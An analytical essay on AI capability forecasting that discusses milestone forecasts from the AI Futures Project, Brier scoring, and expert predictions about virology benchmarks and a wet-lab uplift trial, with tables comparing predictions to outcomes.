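In August the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. This assumption can change a forecast considerably. If someone gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance that it arrives by then falls below half, to 0.7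 × 0.6 = 42%.

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a slightly different condition. If a company held back a model for two months of safety tests, development would not be going as fast as is feasible, but people could disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial. They would have to settle that before scoring the forecast.

The forecast moved in November mainly in response to evidence. Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest influence. SAR is harder to reach than AC, so the change of milestone alone would have made the date later.

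That evidence also counts against their August model. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the 1.7x they later inferred. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A 4% forecast for something that happens scores (1 − 0.04)² = 0.92, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

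But the 1.7x speed-up is an estimate based on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, which outsiders can't check. With the lower share suggested by Tadepalli's argument, the speed-up falls to 1.4x. In that case, the event didn't happen, and the 4% forecast scores 0.04² = 0.0016, which is nearly perfect rather than terrible.

One wrong input can also ruin a careful model. Another reader of the February grading quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on an older model of AI timelines by Cotra. The model was fairly accurate about how much companies would spend and how much computing power they could buy, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The retrospective puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about 4 times better at 30% a year and 243 times better at 200%.

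### Virology tests and laboratory work

Forecasters also expected a milestone unrelated to automating AI research to come later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports when 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters expected AI to reach a series of capabilities. One was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030.

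The institute and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, then tested human teams and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best one in April 2025. By the institute's account, AI reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey, so the experts weren't necessarily wrong about what AI could do at the time, but their forecasts were still off by more than four years. AI had also been closer than many people realised, since SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* found that models had begun to surpass individual experts about a year earlier.

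The median expert in the study put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. An expert who held both views should have raised their risk estimate about fivefold on learning of o3's result.

A later survey shows little sign of that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different groups of people and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Many respondents may not have heard about the virology result, or may have trusted the safeguards. They may also have decided that the test meant less once AI had passed it, as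 people did with chess.

If so, they had some reason to. The same survey asked for predictions about a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half had the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025. The share who completed all three core tasks was:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
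| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. The actual percentages represent about five people and four, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but its results are hard to reconcile with 27%. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would answer hard questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do the work, so a forecast of when AI would pass the test would have been a poor guide to when it would become dangerous.

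### Whether milestones reduce disagreement

The best place to look for an answer is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set up with 339 experts to replace bold claims with precise forecasts. In spring 2026, its members dated both a milestone and AGI:

| | Eight-hour tasks at 80% | AGI, if the panel ever agrees it exists |
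|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 2030 | 2050 |
| Median superforecaster | 2028 | 2047 |

Experts and superforecasters differed by two years on the milestone and three on AGI, but relative to the time remaining, they were further apart on the milestone. Experts thought the milestone would take about twice as long as superforecasters did, and AGI only 14% longer. The public's median for the milestone was 2037, later than both groups' forecasts.

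It isn't obvious which comparison to use. Lifland argued in August that ratios can mislead, because forecasts of one day and ten days differ tenfold but call for much the same action. But he also thought a one-year difference matters more when the event is close.

Both comparisons are also between groups, but the spread among individual experts matters more, and the institute's announcement doesn't give it for either event. The range from 2039 to 2065 for AGI shows how uncertain the median expert is, not how much experts disagree. If every expert gave exactly that range, they would all agree. Prediction platforms don't provide the missing figures either. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, for instance, covers only Anthropic models of about the scale of Claude Opus 4, so its answers wouldn't be comparable with the panel's. There is too little public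 data to show whether experts disagree less about milestones than about AGI.

Forecasters can disagree even when a milestone is precisely defined. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. The institute also found that people who gave similar forecasts often had very different reasons.

Milestones make it easier to find out why people disagree. In April 2026, the group's model forecast AC in June 2028 with Kokotajlo's median settings and 17 months later, in November 2029, with Lifland's. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed four months of the gap to their different doubling times and another 14 to the different horizons they required for AC, which together come to slightly more than the gap. It would be very hard to do this for two people's dates for AGI. Even so,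 Lifland thought the biggest difference outside the model was "pure vibes", because progress in coding agents felt to Kokotajlo as though it led to AC by 2027 or 2028.

Kokotajlo and Lifland found the source of their disagreement but didn't resolve it. In August, a reader noticed that their dates for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) had not moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away. Lifland called this somewhat concerning. By November, both expected SAR in 2027, because METR had published an estimate that surprised them. The team's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 still ranged from 35% to 65%.

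Parry and colleagues also saw forecasts of outbreak risk converge. Three months after their first survey, they told participants the results of the laboratory trial and showed them one another's forecasts. The range of estimates then became much narrower. The trial results may have persuaded participants, or they may have moved towards the group's forecasts after seeing them. Researchers could separate these effects by showing half of the participants only the trial results.
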